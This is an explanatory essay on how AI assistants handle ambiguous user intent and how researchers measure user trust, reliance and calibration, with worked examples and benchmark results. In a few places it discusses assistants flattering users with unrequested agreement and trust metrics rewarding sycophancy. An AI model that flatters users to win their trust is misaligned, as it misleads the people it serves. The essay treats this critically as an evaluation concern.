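A system that stores only its best guess has no basis for deciding when to check it. Many systems keep a probability for each possible value, such as 0.7 for Friday and 0.3 for Thursday, and update it after every turn. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) instead turns a classifier's output into a set of intents that contains the true one at a confidence level the developer chooses. If the set holds one intent, the system goes ahead. If it holds a few, the system asks a question based on them, and if it holds too many, it asks the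 user to rephrase or hands over to a person. Raising the confidence level makes the sets larger.

None of this transfers easily to open-ended chat, because nobody can list everything people might want from a general assistant. A classifier with the labels "career advice" and "emotional support" could assign either to the message about quitting, and neither would show whether the user wants encouragement or an honest objection. Finer labels don't help much, because the relevant distinction changes from message to message. Researchers have instead started writing out each message's possible readings in ordinary sentences.

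### Entropy as a measure of clarity

Suppose an assistant considers two readings of the message. It gives a probability of 60% to "the user has decided and wants encouragement" and 40% to "the user is undecided and wants an honest opinion". Entropy summarises how spread out such probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

Entropy is 0 when only one reading is possible and 1 bit when two readings are equally likely. If one reading is 90% likely and the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

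*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) estimates the probabilities of a user's possible intents by having a language model write a clarifying question and then generate several answers the user might give. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. If six of ten answers ask for encouragement and four ask for an opinion, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The method aims to separate ambiguity in the request from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model may not know when an obscure battle took place, but the question is still clear, so asking the user what they meant would not help.

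The entropy also depends on how finely the program groups the answers. Splitting "wants encouragement" into "wants a quick cheer" and "wants a list of reasons" raises the entropy without making the message less clear. Evaluators can compare entropies only if they used the same grouping rule for each.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Entropy doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Decision theory accounts for this with the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome if the assistant hears the user's answer to a question before acting, rather than acting now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models by having the assistant ask only if the value of the answer exceeds the burden of the question on the user.

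In the two-reading example, suppose a reply to the right reading scores +1, a reply to the wrong one scores −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.15 for the time and annoyance it causes.

- Answering now is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20.
- Asking first is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, if the user's answer settles which reading is right.

So the assistant should ask. With a probability p for the likelier reading, answering is worth 2p − 1, which reaches 0.85 when p is 92.5%. Below that level, asking pays. The general version is:

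ask while p < 1 − (cost of the question) / (value of a right reading − value of a wrong one)

If the wrong reading were worth −9, because it might lead the user to resign, the threshold would rise to 98.5%. If it were worth 0.8, because both readings call for nearly the same reply, the threshold would fall to 25%. The likelier of two readings always has a probability of at least 50%, so in that case the assistant should never ask, even though the entropy is still 0.97 bits. A fixed confidence threshold can't handle both situations. Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

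The sum changes again if the user can correct a wrong reply. Suppose a misreading annoys the user, which reduces the reply's value by 0.30, but the user then explains and gets the right reply. Answering immediately is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, slightly more than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that considers this possibility when deciding whether to ask or act. On ambiguous factual questions put to GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as this approach for similar accuracy. In a simulated kitchen, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, while a model specially trained to ask satisfied 44% with about five times as many questions.

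Corrections only help when the user notices the mistake in time. A user who wanted an honest opinion about resigning and is told "You're right" may not realise that the assistant misread the request, and might resign before finding out.

### Why the probabilities and the list of readings matter

The 92.5% threshold assumes that the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, so that readings it gives a 95% probability are right 95% of the time. If they were right only 70% of the time, the assistant would still answer without asking, because it would expect a value of 0.90. It would actually get 0.40 on average, compared with 0.85 for asking. An evaluator can check calibration by collecting cases where the assistant reported about 95%, asking those users what they meant, and counting how often the assistant was right.

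The list of readings also has to be complete. If the assistant overlooked a third reading, such as quitting cigarettes, with a probability of 20%, the true probabilities of the other two would be 48% and 32%. The entropy would be 1.50 bits instead of 0.97, and answering the most likely reading would be worth −0.04 instead of 0.20. A question that offers only the two original options could make things worse, because the user might pick the closer one to move on.

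Models miss some of the possible readings of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the readings a question allows from those a particular model has the information to answer. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and another for the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson). A model with information about only one of the films would report no ambiguity. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, larger models recovered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of recovering them all.

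One method for estimating a model's knowledge has the model list possible answers, rewrite the question to fit each one, and then answer the rewritten questions. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. This removes readings the model made up but can't add any it missed, so low entropy from a single model is weak evidence that a message is clear. Pooling readings from several models and a few people would give a better list, at least for a test set.

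### Whether models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which annotators had labelled ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

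The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent awareness of ambiguity was a tendency to answer yes. The models were also instructed to answer, and giving both answers to a trivia question may be more helpful than asking which film the user meant. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

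Newer models still have trouble when important information is missing. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. Before submitting a plan, the model could question a simulated colleague who had facts missing from the request and the records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00.

This test is strong because it computes how much each fact is worth. For each hidden fact, a program looks for the plan with the smallest loss in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. If one plan is best in both cases, the loss is zero and there is no reason to ask. The researchers paired many of the valuable facts with worthless ones that sound just as important, such as another vehicle's return time, which doesn't affect the best plan. A model that asks about everything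 will find both kinds equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't work | Average loss, facts hidden | Average loss, facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

A loss of 0 means the best possible plan, and 1 means a plan that nobody could carry out. The last two columns show separately how well each model learned the user's situation and how well it did the task. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from failing to learn them. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys, so they favored useful questions only weakly. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol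 asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts it needed.

The test is harder than ordinary work because its rules let the colleague answer only questions about a specific object. If a model asks "Is there anything else I should know?", it gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the driver. The scores measure how well models work out what to ask, and may understate how well they would do with a cooperative person.

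Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and they suggest that it used the additional effort to compose a better answer.

### Simulated users who reveal their goals gradually

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the user's side of the conversation more realistic. Its simulated users start with a vague travel request and hint at their preferences only when the assistant asks about the right topic, or after several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule. For each part of the trip, the assistant scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another option that meets every preference and 0 for anything else.

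When the assistant could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 brought out the most preferences (34%), but only 26% came from its own questions, and the simulated users volunteered the rest. In a second version, assistants could recommend several options and were scored on the best one. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, but the share of preferences it brought out fell from 27% to 15%. It scored higher by offering more choices, so the higher score doesn't show that it understood users better.

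These models are more than a year old, so the design is now more useful than the scores. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds a useful comparison between the number of hidden details an assistant recovers and the number of questions it asks, using both patient and impatient simulated users. The number of questions matters because an assistant that needs 20 to recover every detail would exhaust most people.

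Simulated users can also bias the results. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the colleague in the planning tasks, over 79 sessions. When the assistant submitted a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often just saying that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%. The assistant's first plans failed more often with the simulated user than with people (49% against 33%), but its final plans failed slightly less often, so the simulation wasn't consistently easier for the assistant. After the researchers adjusted the simulation to match the human replies, it left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies. Any benchmark with simulated users needs a comparison like this before readers can rely much on its absolute scores.

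### Instructions split across several messages

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects models' performance. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into small pieces. In one condition the model received the whole instruction at once, and in another a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran each condition ten times with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

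Models' performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. (A caption in the paper gives 35%, but the results for individual models support 39%.) When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment, splitting an instruction into just two messages also caused the drop.

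Laban and colleagues also separated a model's best performance from its consistency. For each instruction, they compared the 90th percentile of the ten scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models could usually do the task, but they often went wrong early by guessing missing details and proposing a full solution too soon, then building on it. Restating everything at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with complete instructions.

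Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. Using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the drop. This supports measuring interpretation and execution separately, but working out what the user means is still part of the assistant's job.

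The problem is smaller now but remains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%.

The team then replayed the conversations with the assistant's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". If the models' own premature guesses were the main cause, this should have reversed most of the drop in scores, but scores rose by only 0.027 on average. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding, where the earlier drafts were apparently useful.

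### When the user changes their mind

The split-instruction test doesn't include users who revise what they said earlier, as real users do. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which simulated users replace some details and withdraw others before asking for a result. They kept a withdrawn request only if obeying it would change the grade, so the test detects models that act on outdated information.

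All eight models did far worse when they had to work out the final request from a conversation with revisions than when they were given it directly. They completed 58% to 64% of 125 tasks perfectly when given the request directly, and 18% to 26% when working from the conversations with the most revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18% and GPT-5.4 from 61% to 22%. Conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. The average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.47 for conversations with revisions, and 0.73 for matching conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions.

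When Zhang and colleagues gave one model an exact statement of the user's final intent alongside the old conversation, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still far below 0.78. Misidentifying the final request was therefore only part of the problem. Outdated text apparently still affected the answer even when the model had the correct version. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a simple case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) makes the test harder by including users who miscommunicate and change their intent without saying so.

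### When the user doesn't know yet

All of these benchmarks need a right answer, so each simulated user has a definite goal from the start or follows a script of changes. Qian and colleagues point out that people often make a request before they have fully formed their goal, but even their simulated travellers have fixed preferences that they hold back. By contrast, if the person writing about quitting is undecided, they have no settled intention for the assistant to discover, so 60% and 40% can't be the probabilities that they hold one intention or the other.

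A clarifying question can also change what the user intends. "What would you live on next month?" draws attention to money, while "What has stopped you leaving before now?" draws it to the user's frustration. Counting the details recovered doesn't measure whether either question helped. An evaluator could randomly assign differently worded questions to consenting users and compare what they decide. If the wording changes their decisions, the assistant is partly creating their intent, not just discovering it. Asking the same users a week later whether the decision still seems like their own would help distinguish useful reflection from steering.

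### When the user hides their intent

Some users conceal what they want. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the whole exchange can. The model has to notice the pattern and de-escalate. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and it reports significant gains on every set.

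A classifier that labels messages one at a time would probably miss these cases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 on some topic involves a plan to hurt someone, and a user sends four messages that are each five times as likely in such a conversation as in any other. One message alone raises the probability to about 0.05%. If the four are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625, and raise the probability to about 6%.

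At 6%, the user is still probably harmless, so an accusation would usually be wrong, but carrying on as normal would be reckless if the possible harm is serious. A clarifying question is also less useful here than in the earlier calculation, because a user who is hiding something may lie. The assistant can choose a reply that is acceptable under both readings, such as asking how the user is doing while withholding dangerous details. Evaluators should score these tests alongside matched conversations with innocent users, because a model could otherwise do well by treating every user as a suspect.

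### Signs of misunderstanding in real conversations

Live traffic has no labels for intent, but users' behavior can suggest that an assistant misunderstood them. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) recommends tracking the reformulation rate, which is how often users rephrase a request because the reply was irrelevant or missed the point. In home search, the paper's subject, a high rate for requests like "somewhere walkable with character" and a low rate for "three bedrooms under $400,000" would show that the system handles vague requests worse than specific ones. A program can find likely rephrasings by looking for consecutive user messages with similar meanings.

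Each clue also has an innocent explanation:

| What the user does | How it could indicate a misunderstanding | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The reply missed the point | The reply gave the user a better idea of what to ask for |
| Writes "No, I meant…" | The assistant chose the wrong reading | The user has changed their mind |
| Stops replying | The user gave up | The user got what they needed |

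An explicit correction is the strongest of the three clues, and abandonment is close to useless by itself. Evaluators can find out how often each clue is misleading by having people read a sample of conversations or by asking the users. They will probably still miss misreadings that users enjoy. Users will probably object to unrequested criticism but may not object to unrequested agreement, so the correction rate could fall as an assistant becomes more flattering.

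Companies can also estimate satisfaction from transcripts by training a model on some users' ratings and applying it to everyone else. Gooding and Grefenstette's results show that this can work fairly well for comparing conversations. It works less well for counting unhappy users, because a model that minimises its average squared error makes predictions that vary less than the real ratings. If its predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.5, they have half the spread. With roughly bell-shaped scores, about one real rating in 44 would be at least two standard deviations below average. Only about one prediction in 30,000 would be that low, so the company would conclude that almost nobody was very dissatisfied.

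Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the assistant understood the user, because users can dislike a reply when the assistant understood them and like one when it didn't. A survey of a small random sample of users could separate the two by including both "Did the assistant understand what you wanted?" and "Was the reply useful?" The user who wrote "Tell me I'm right" might well answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

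## Measuring trust and reliance at one point in time

A user may feel understood by an assistant and still have no good reason to act on its reply. An evaluator can ask users how much they trust the assistant or observe what they do with its advice. These two methods often give different results, and neither shows whether the assistant deserves the trust.

### What trust questionnaires cover

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) identifies Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation as the most common starting point. Lee and See's definition applies only where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone taking advice on whether to resign needs trust, because bad advice could leave them without an income, but nobody needs it to accept an answer they can check at a glance.

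Mayer and colleagues argued in 1995 that people base trust on another person's ability, integrity and benevolence. For the user who wrote "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right.", ability includes knowing employment law, integrity includes telling them something they don't want to hear, and benevolence means wanting what is good for them. Lee and See adapted these to machines as performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it).

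Perceived trustworthiness is a user's opinion of these qualities, and it differs from trust. A user may consider an assistant competent and still not want to depend on it for a decision this large.

Researchers most often use a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automated systems. Seven items are statements of trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five are statements of distrust. Researchers often replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" without retesting the scale, although the new wording may change what people think of when they answer.

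### How researchers build and test a scale

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduces the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI). The team started from a distinction between affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond, and cognitive trust, which comes from judging someone's competence. They wrote four statements for each kind, and people rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The team tried the statements on simulated respondents generated by GPT-4, then surveyed 1,000 US adults, 521 of whom had used a language model.

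They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. A factor is an unobserved quality that could explain such a pattern, and an item's loading is how strongly it is related to the factor. If a single factor explains all the answers, then:

correlation between two items = loading of the first × loading of the second

If two items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the predicted correlation between them is 0.56. If several items correlate much more strongly with one another than their loadings predict, they probably share something else, and the researcher adds another factor. Researchers usually look for factors in one part of the sample and test the result on the rest, because a structure based on chance patterns will fit new people badly.

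De Duro and colleagues found mixed statistical evidence on whether TILLMI had one factor or two, and chose two partly because their theory predicted two. They called the factors closeness and reliance, where "reliance" means a self-reported attitude, not the behaviour of acting on advice. After they removed two items that loaded on both factors, a two-factor model of the remaining six fitted the second part of the sample very well. But the two factors correlated at 0.94, and earlier in the analysis the team had taken a correlation below 0.85 as a sign that both factors were worth keeping.

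One item was also ambiguous. People who agree with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" could be expressing trust or caution. The human respondents seem to have reacted mainly to the opening words, while GPT-4 may have responded to the whole sentence, so simulated respondents are a poor substitute for people when an item is ambiguous. One of the deleted items was the only one to mention hallucinations, meaning facts that a model makes up. De Duro and colleagues consider it redundant because the other reliance items carry the same information. That may be true statistically, but a developer who wants to know whether hallucinations reduce trust would lack the most relevant question.

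In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) gave the original eight TILLMI items to 770 adults in Italy before each of four weekly chats. They dropped the item about the last word, kept the two that the US team had removed, and found one factor instead of two. The resulting seven-item version shares only five items with the six-item US version, so their total scores aren't comparable.

### How many kinds of trust there are

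In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues present a newer scale with one item for each of eight qualities, including accuracy, privacy, fairness and safety. Users rate the assistant they use most from 0 to 10 on statements that begin "I trust my primary LLM will…". Among 752 UK users, a single factor accounted for most of the shared variation in the answers.

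Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, started with 72 items and kept 22. They found four factors in large samples from China and the United States: affective trust, competence trust, perceived risk, and benevolence and integrity combined. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used an older 11-item scale with 403 US adults. They tried to separate benevolence from integrity, but the two correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

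| Scale and test | People in the analysis | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Jian's 12 items, tested by Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 | Trust; distrust |
| Six-item TILLMI, De Duro and colleagues | 521 in the US | Closeness; reliance |
| Seven-item TILLMI, Carrillo and colleagues | 701 in Italy | General trust |
| Eight-item trustworthiness scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues | 752 in the UK | Perceived trustworthiness |
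| 22-item scale, Sun and colleagues | 1,546, then 1,426, in China and the US | Affective trust; competence trust; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk |
| 11-item scale, Liu and colleagues | 403 in the US | Human-like trust; functionality trust |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of items, because a factor analysis can only find groups among the items people answered. Sun and colleagues included statements such as "AI is my close friend", which have no counterpart in the eight-item scale. That scale also has only one item for each quality, too few to form a group. Its single factor therefore doesn't show that users see privacy and accuracy as the same thing. Users gave their assistants an average of 7.9 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for keeping data secure.

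The wording of questionnaire items can also create separate factors. Scharowski and colleagues showed people both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that Jian's scale worked acceptably only when they scored trust and distrust separately. They argue that these are distinct attitudes, since a person can feel both confident and suspicious. But all the distrust items are negative statements, which people who skim or tend to agree with everything answer differently from positive ones. A fairer test would include negatively worded trust items and check whether answers group by meaning or by wording.

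The correlation of 0.966 means that benevolence and integrity shared about 93% of their variance (0.966²). Even if each subscale had a reliability of 0.9, the difference between a person's two scores would have a reliability of only about 0.23, so a gap between them would mostly be noise. But these participants were rating a chatbot they had never used from a short description, so they had no evidence that could make them think it kind but dishonest. Long-term users of an assistant that flatters them might rate the two qualities differently.

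### What a single trust score hides

Evaluators often average all the items into one number, which is reasonable when they rise and fall together for the same reasons. Otherwise, very different users can get similar scores. Suppose one person rates every trust and distrust item on Jian's scale 6 out of 7, and another rates them all 2. After the evaluator reverses the distrust items, the averages are 4.3 and 3.7. Both look like moderate trust, although the first person has strong, conflicting feelings and the second has hardly any.

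A single score can also hide the effect of a change to the product. If an update makes an assistant warmer but less accurate, affective trust may rise by as much as competence trust falls, leaving the average unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that people who read that a chatbot was American reported 0.26 standard deviations more human-like trust than people who read that it was Chinese, while functionality trust was the same. This is better evidence that human-like trust and functionality trust are distinct than a factor analysis of one survey would be.

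Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which Sun and colleagues found only in part. For some items, people with the same level of trust gave higher answers in one country than in the other, so raw averages for China and the US aren't directly comparable.

Reporting each part separately avoids most of these problems. An evaluator who can ask only a few questions should choose ones relevant to the decision at hand, such as whether users expect correct tax advice.

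### Weight of advice

Behavioural measures record what people do with advice. Most use a method that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on advice between people. A person gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the standard score is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

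Suppose the user who wants to resign expects to need 100 days to find another job. The assistant suggests 140, and the user settles on 130. The user moved 30 of the 40 days toward the assistant's estimate, so the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The score doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was wise. If the search takes 150 days, the user's error has fallen from 50 days to 20. If it takes 90, the error has grown from 10 days to 40, but the weight of advice is still 0.75.

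It is also unreliable when the user's initial estimate is close to the assistant's advice. With an initial estimate of 138 and a final one of 141, the same advice gives a score of 1.5. If the initial estimate equals the advice, 140, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

For questions with separate options, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. This too measures how much people rely on the AI, whether or not they should.

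### Appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, an evaluator has to know which answers are correct. Suppose users answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see an AI's answers and then decide whether to change their own. They keep their answer when they already agree with the AI.

| Before the advice | Cases | What users do | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | Keep their answer | 30 |
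| User wrong, AI right | 40 | Switch in 30 | 30 |
| User right, AI wrong | 20 | Hold firm in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keep their answer | 0 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that leave out the cases where both gave the same answer, since these don't show whether the advice had any influence:

relative AI reliance = switches to a correct answer / cases where the user was wrong and the AI right = 30/40 = 0.75

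relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the user was right and the AI wrong = 8/20 = 0.40

These users are good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice. They get 50% correct on their own and 68% with the AI, but the AI alone would have scored 70%. If they had always recognised whether they or the AI was right, they would have reached 90%.

An evaluator should report both measures, because someone who accepts everything scores 1 on relative AI reliance but 0 on relative self-reliance. The scores of someone who switches at random also add up to 1 on average, however often they switch. Here the sum is 1.15, because users switched in 75% of cases when the AI was right and 60% when it was wrong. They were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. If the same 42 switches had been spread at random over the 60 disagreements, 64% of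 the final answers would have been correct, so this ability added four percentage points.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that only ten used this approach. Another ten used an older definition that counts any wrong final answer matching the AI's as over-reliance, even if the user held that answer from the start. By that definition, the users above over-relied in 22 of the 30 cases where the AI was wrong, or 73%. The AI misled them in 12 of the 20 cases where it could have, or 60%.

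These experiments differ from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, people answered before they saw the advice, which users of chat assistants rarely do. Answering first could make people more likely to defend their answer, or better at spotting mistakes because they have thought the question through. Most participants were also novices, and about a third of the studies used simulated AI instead of a working system.

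### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking a language model questions about research papers. The interface linked the claims in the model's answers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. People may have doubted the model but trusted the more transparent interface around it, or the interface may have reassured some users and alarmed others. The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in reliance, since an experiment of this size has a good chance of detecting only effects larger than about half a standard deviation.

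A larger experiment by Liu and colleagues found a similar gap with a different cue. Participants read a label describing a chatbot as American or Chinese, then debated the chatbot, which argued against their opinion. Both groups were talking to GPT-4o. On a 100-point scale, average opinions moved towards the chatbot's position, from 25 to 36. Participants who saw the Chinese label said they trusted the chatbot less, but the shift in opinion did not differ significantly between the labels. They rated their trust before the conversation, so it may have risen once the chatbot began to argue well.

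Other cues change behaviour without making it more appropriate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* summarises experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving their decisions, and in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave weak support. Being able to open the sources may help people catch wrong answers, but opening them takes effort, and citations can reassure people who never open them.

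*Explain To Decide* (2023) reviews research in which explanations affected how often people switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Changing how confident an AI sounds has a similar limitation. Experiments show that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model, but Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. More successful interventions include getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a question before they accept an answer. Both take time, and users may turn them off.

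Accuracy alone is a poor test of such cues. Suppose more confident wording makes the users in the 100 questions switch to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. They gain four correct answers and lose two, so accuracy rises from 68% to 70%, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad. With a weaker AI that was right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements and wrong in 40, the same wording would add two correct answers and remove four. An evaluator can check whether a cue helps users tell good advice from bad by testing it with both correct and incorrect answers. Answer length can be tested the same way, if the long and short versions make exactly the same claims.

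### Why higher trust is a poor target

An assistant can score higher on trust because it is better or because it is more reassuring. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) warns that maximising trust risks encouraging over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, which rewards sycophancy.

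A higher trust score isn't necessarily better, since it can also accompany unhealthy use. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) found in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* that people who were more dependent on language models also considered them more trustworthy. The survey doesn't show whether the trust or the dependence came first.

Improving calibration can also mean lowering trust. If a developer finds that its assistant often gets employment law wrong, a warning that reduces users' trust in those answers improves calibration, even though the average trust score falls.

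### What data calibration requires

A general questionnaire can't show whether trust is calibrated, because its scores and the system's accuracy are measured in different units. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't mean the user expects 86% of answers to be correct. The evaluator can check whether ratings are higher for more accurate systems, but not whether they are too high.

Asking for probabilities solves this problem. Before users learn whether an answer is correct, the evaluator asks how likely they think it is to be right, then calculates:

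calibration gap = average stated probability − share of answers that are correct

Suppose users estimate that an assistant is right 85% of the time on both tax and employment law, when it is right 90% of the time on tax and 60% on employment law. They are slightly too cautious about tax (a gap of −5 percentage points) and far too confident about employment law (a gap of 25). With equal numbers of questions on each subject, the overall gap would be only 10 points. Researchers therefore have to measure trust separately for each kind of task, using the questions that users actually ask.

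This works only for trust in competence. No accuracy rate would justify agreeing with "AI is my close friend", one of Sun and colleagues' items for affective trust. Beliefs about privacy need different evidence, such as an audit of how the company stores data, because users can't judge data storage from their conversations.

To find out whether people also act on calibrated trust, an evaluator needs each user's initial answer, the AI's advice, the user's final answer and the correct answer. Cases where the user is initially right and the AI is wrong are especially scarce. If an assistant is wrong on 5% of questions, and users would have got half of those right by themselves, an evaluator needs about 800 questions to collect 20 such cases. With only 20 cases, the relative self-reliance of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.6. Researchers can plant errors to get more cases,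 but users who notice them may become more suspicious than they would be with the real product.

Personal decisions are even harder to evaluate because they may have no correct answer, so an evaluator can't mark advice such as "you should resign" as right or wrong at the time. But the decision depends on questions that do have answers, such as how much notice the user must give and whether they would lose a bonus by leaving now. An evaluator could ask a consenting user for their own answers and how confident they are in the assistant's, then check both sets of answers against the contract. This would show whether the user trusted the assistant appropriately on those points, but not whether they were right to let it influence the decision.

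## Following trust, attachment and well-being over weeks and months

Trust, attachment and well-being can change over weeks or months, so researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to track them. A single survey on the night the user asks about resigning can show whether they trust the assistant too much that night, but not whether that trust has been growing since the spring or whether they have stopped calling the friend they used to talk to about the job.

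### What repeated surveys add

A survey taken once compares people with one another. Suppose Ana usually chats with an assistant for 10 minutes a day and scores 2.0 on a four-point loneliness scale, while Ben usually chats for 40 minutes and scores 3.0. When either of them chats for 10 minutes a day more than usual, their score for that week is 0.2 lower. A single survey of people like Ana and Ben would show that heavier users are lonelier, but not that each person is less lonely in the weeks when they chat more.

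Repeated surveys let researchers split every score into two parts:

score this week = the person's usual level + this week's departure from it

People's usual levels show how they differ from one another, and departures from those levels show what changes together within one person. Neither proves a cause, because something else could explain the pattern. For example, a week off work could give Ana more time both to chat and to see her friends.

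If trust changes in a straight line and the errors are independent, four weekly surveys estimate the total change with a standard error only about 5% smaller than the first and last surveys alone. The two middle surveys are still useful because they show whether the change was gradual or sudden, and help to separate real ups and downs from noise.

### Whether the questionnaire still measures trust

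Comparing scores across weeks also requires measurement invariance. Carrillo and colleagues tested for it in Talk2AI, their four-week study of 770 Italian adults, in three steps:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items belong to the same factor every week.
- **Metric invariance:** each item also has the same loading every week.
- **Scalar invariance:** people with the same level of trust also give the same average answer to each item every week.

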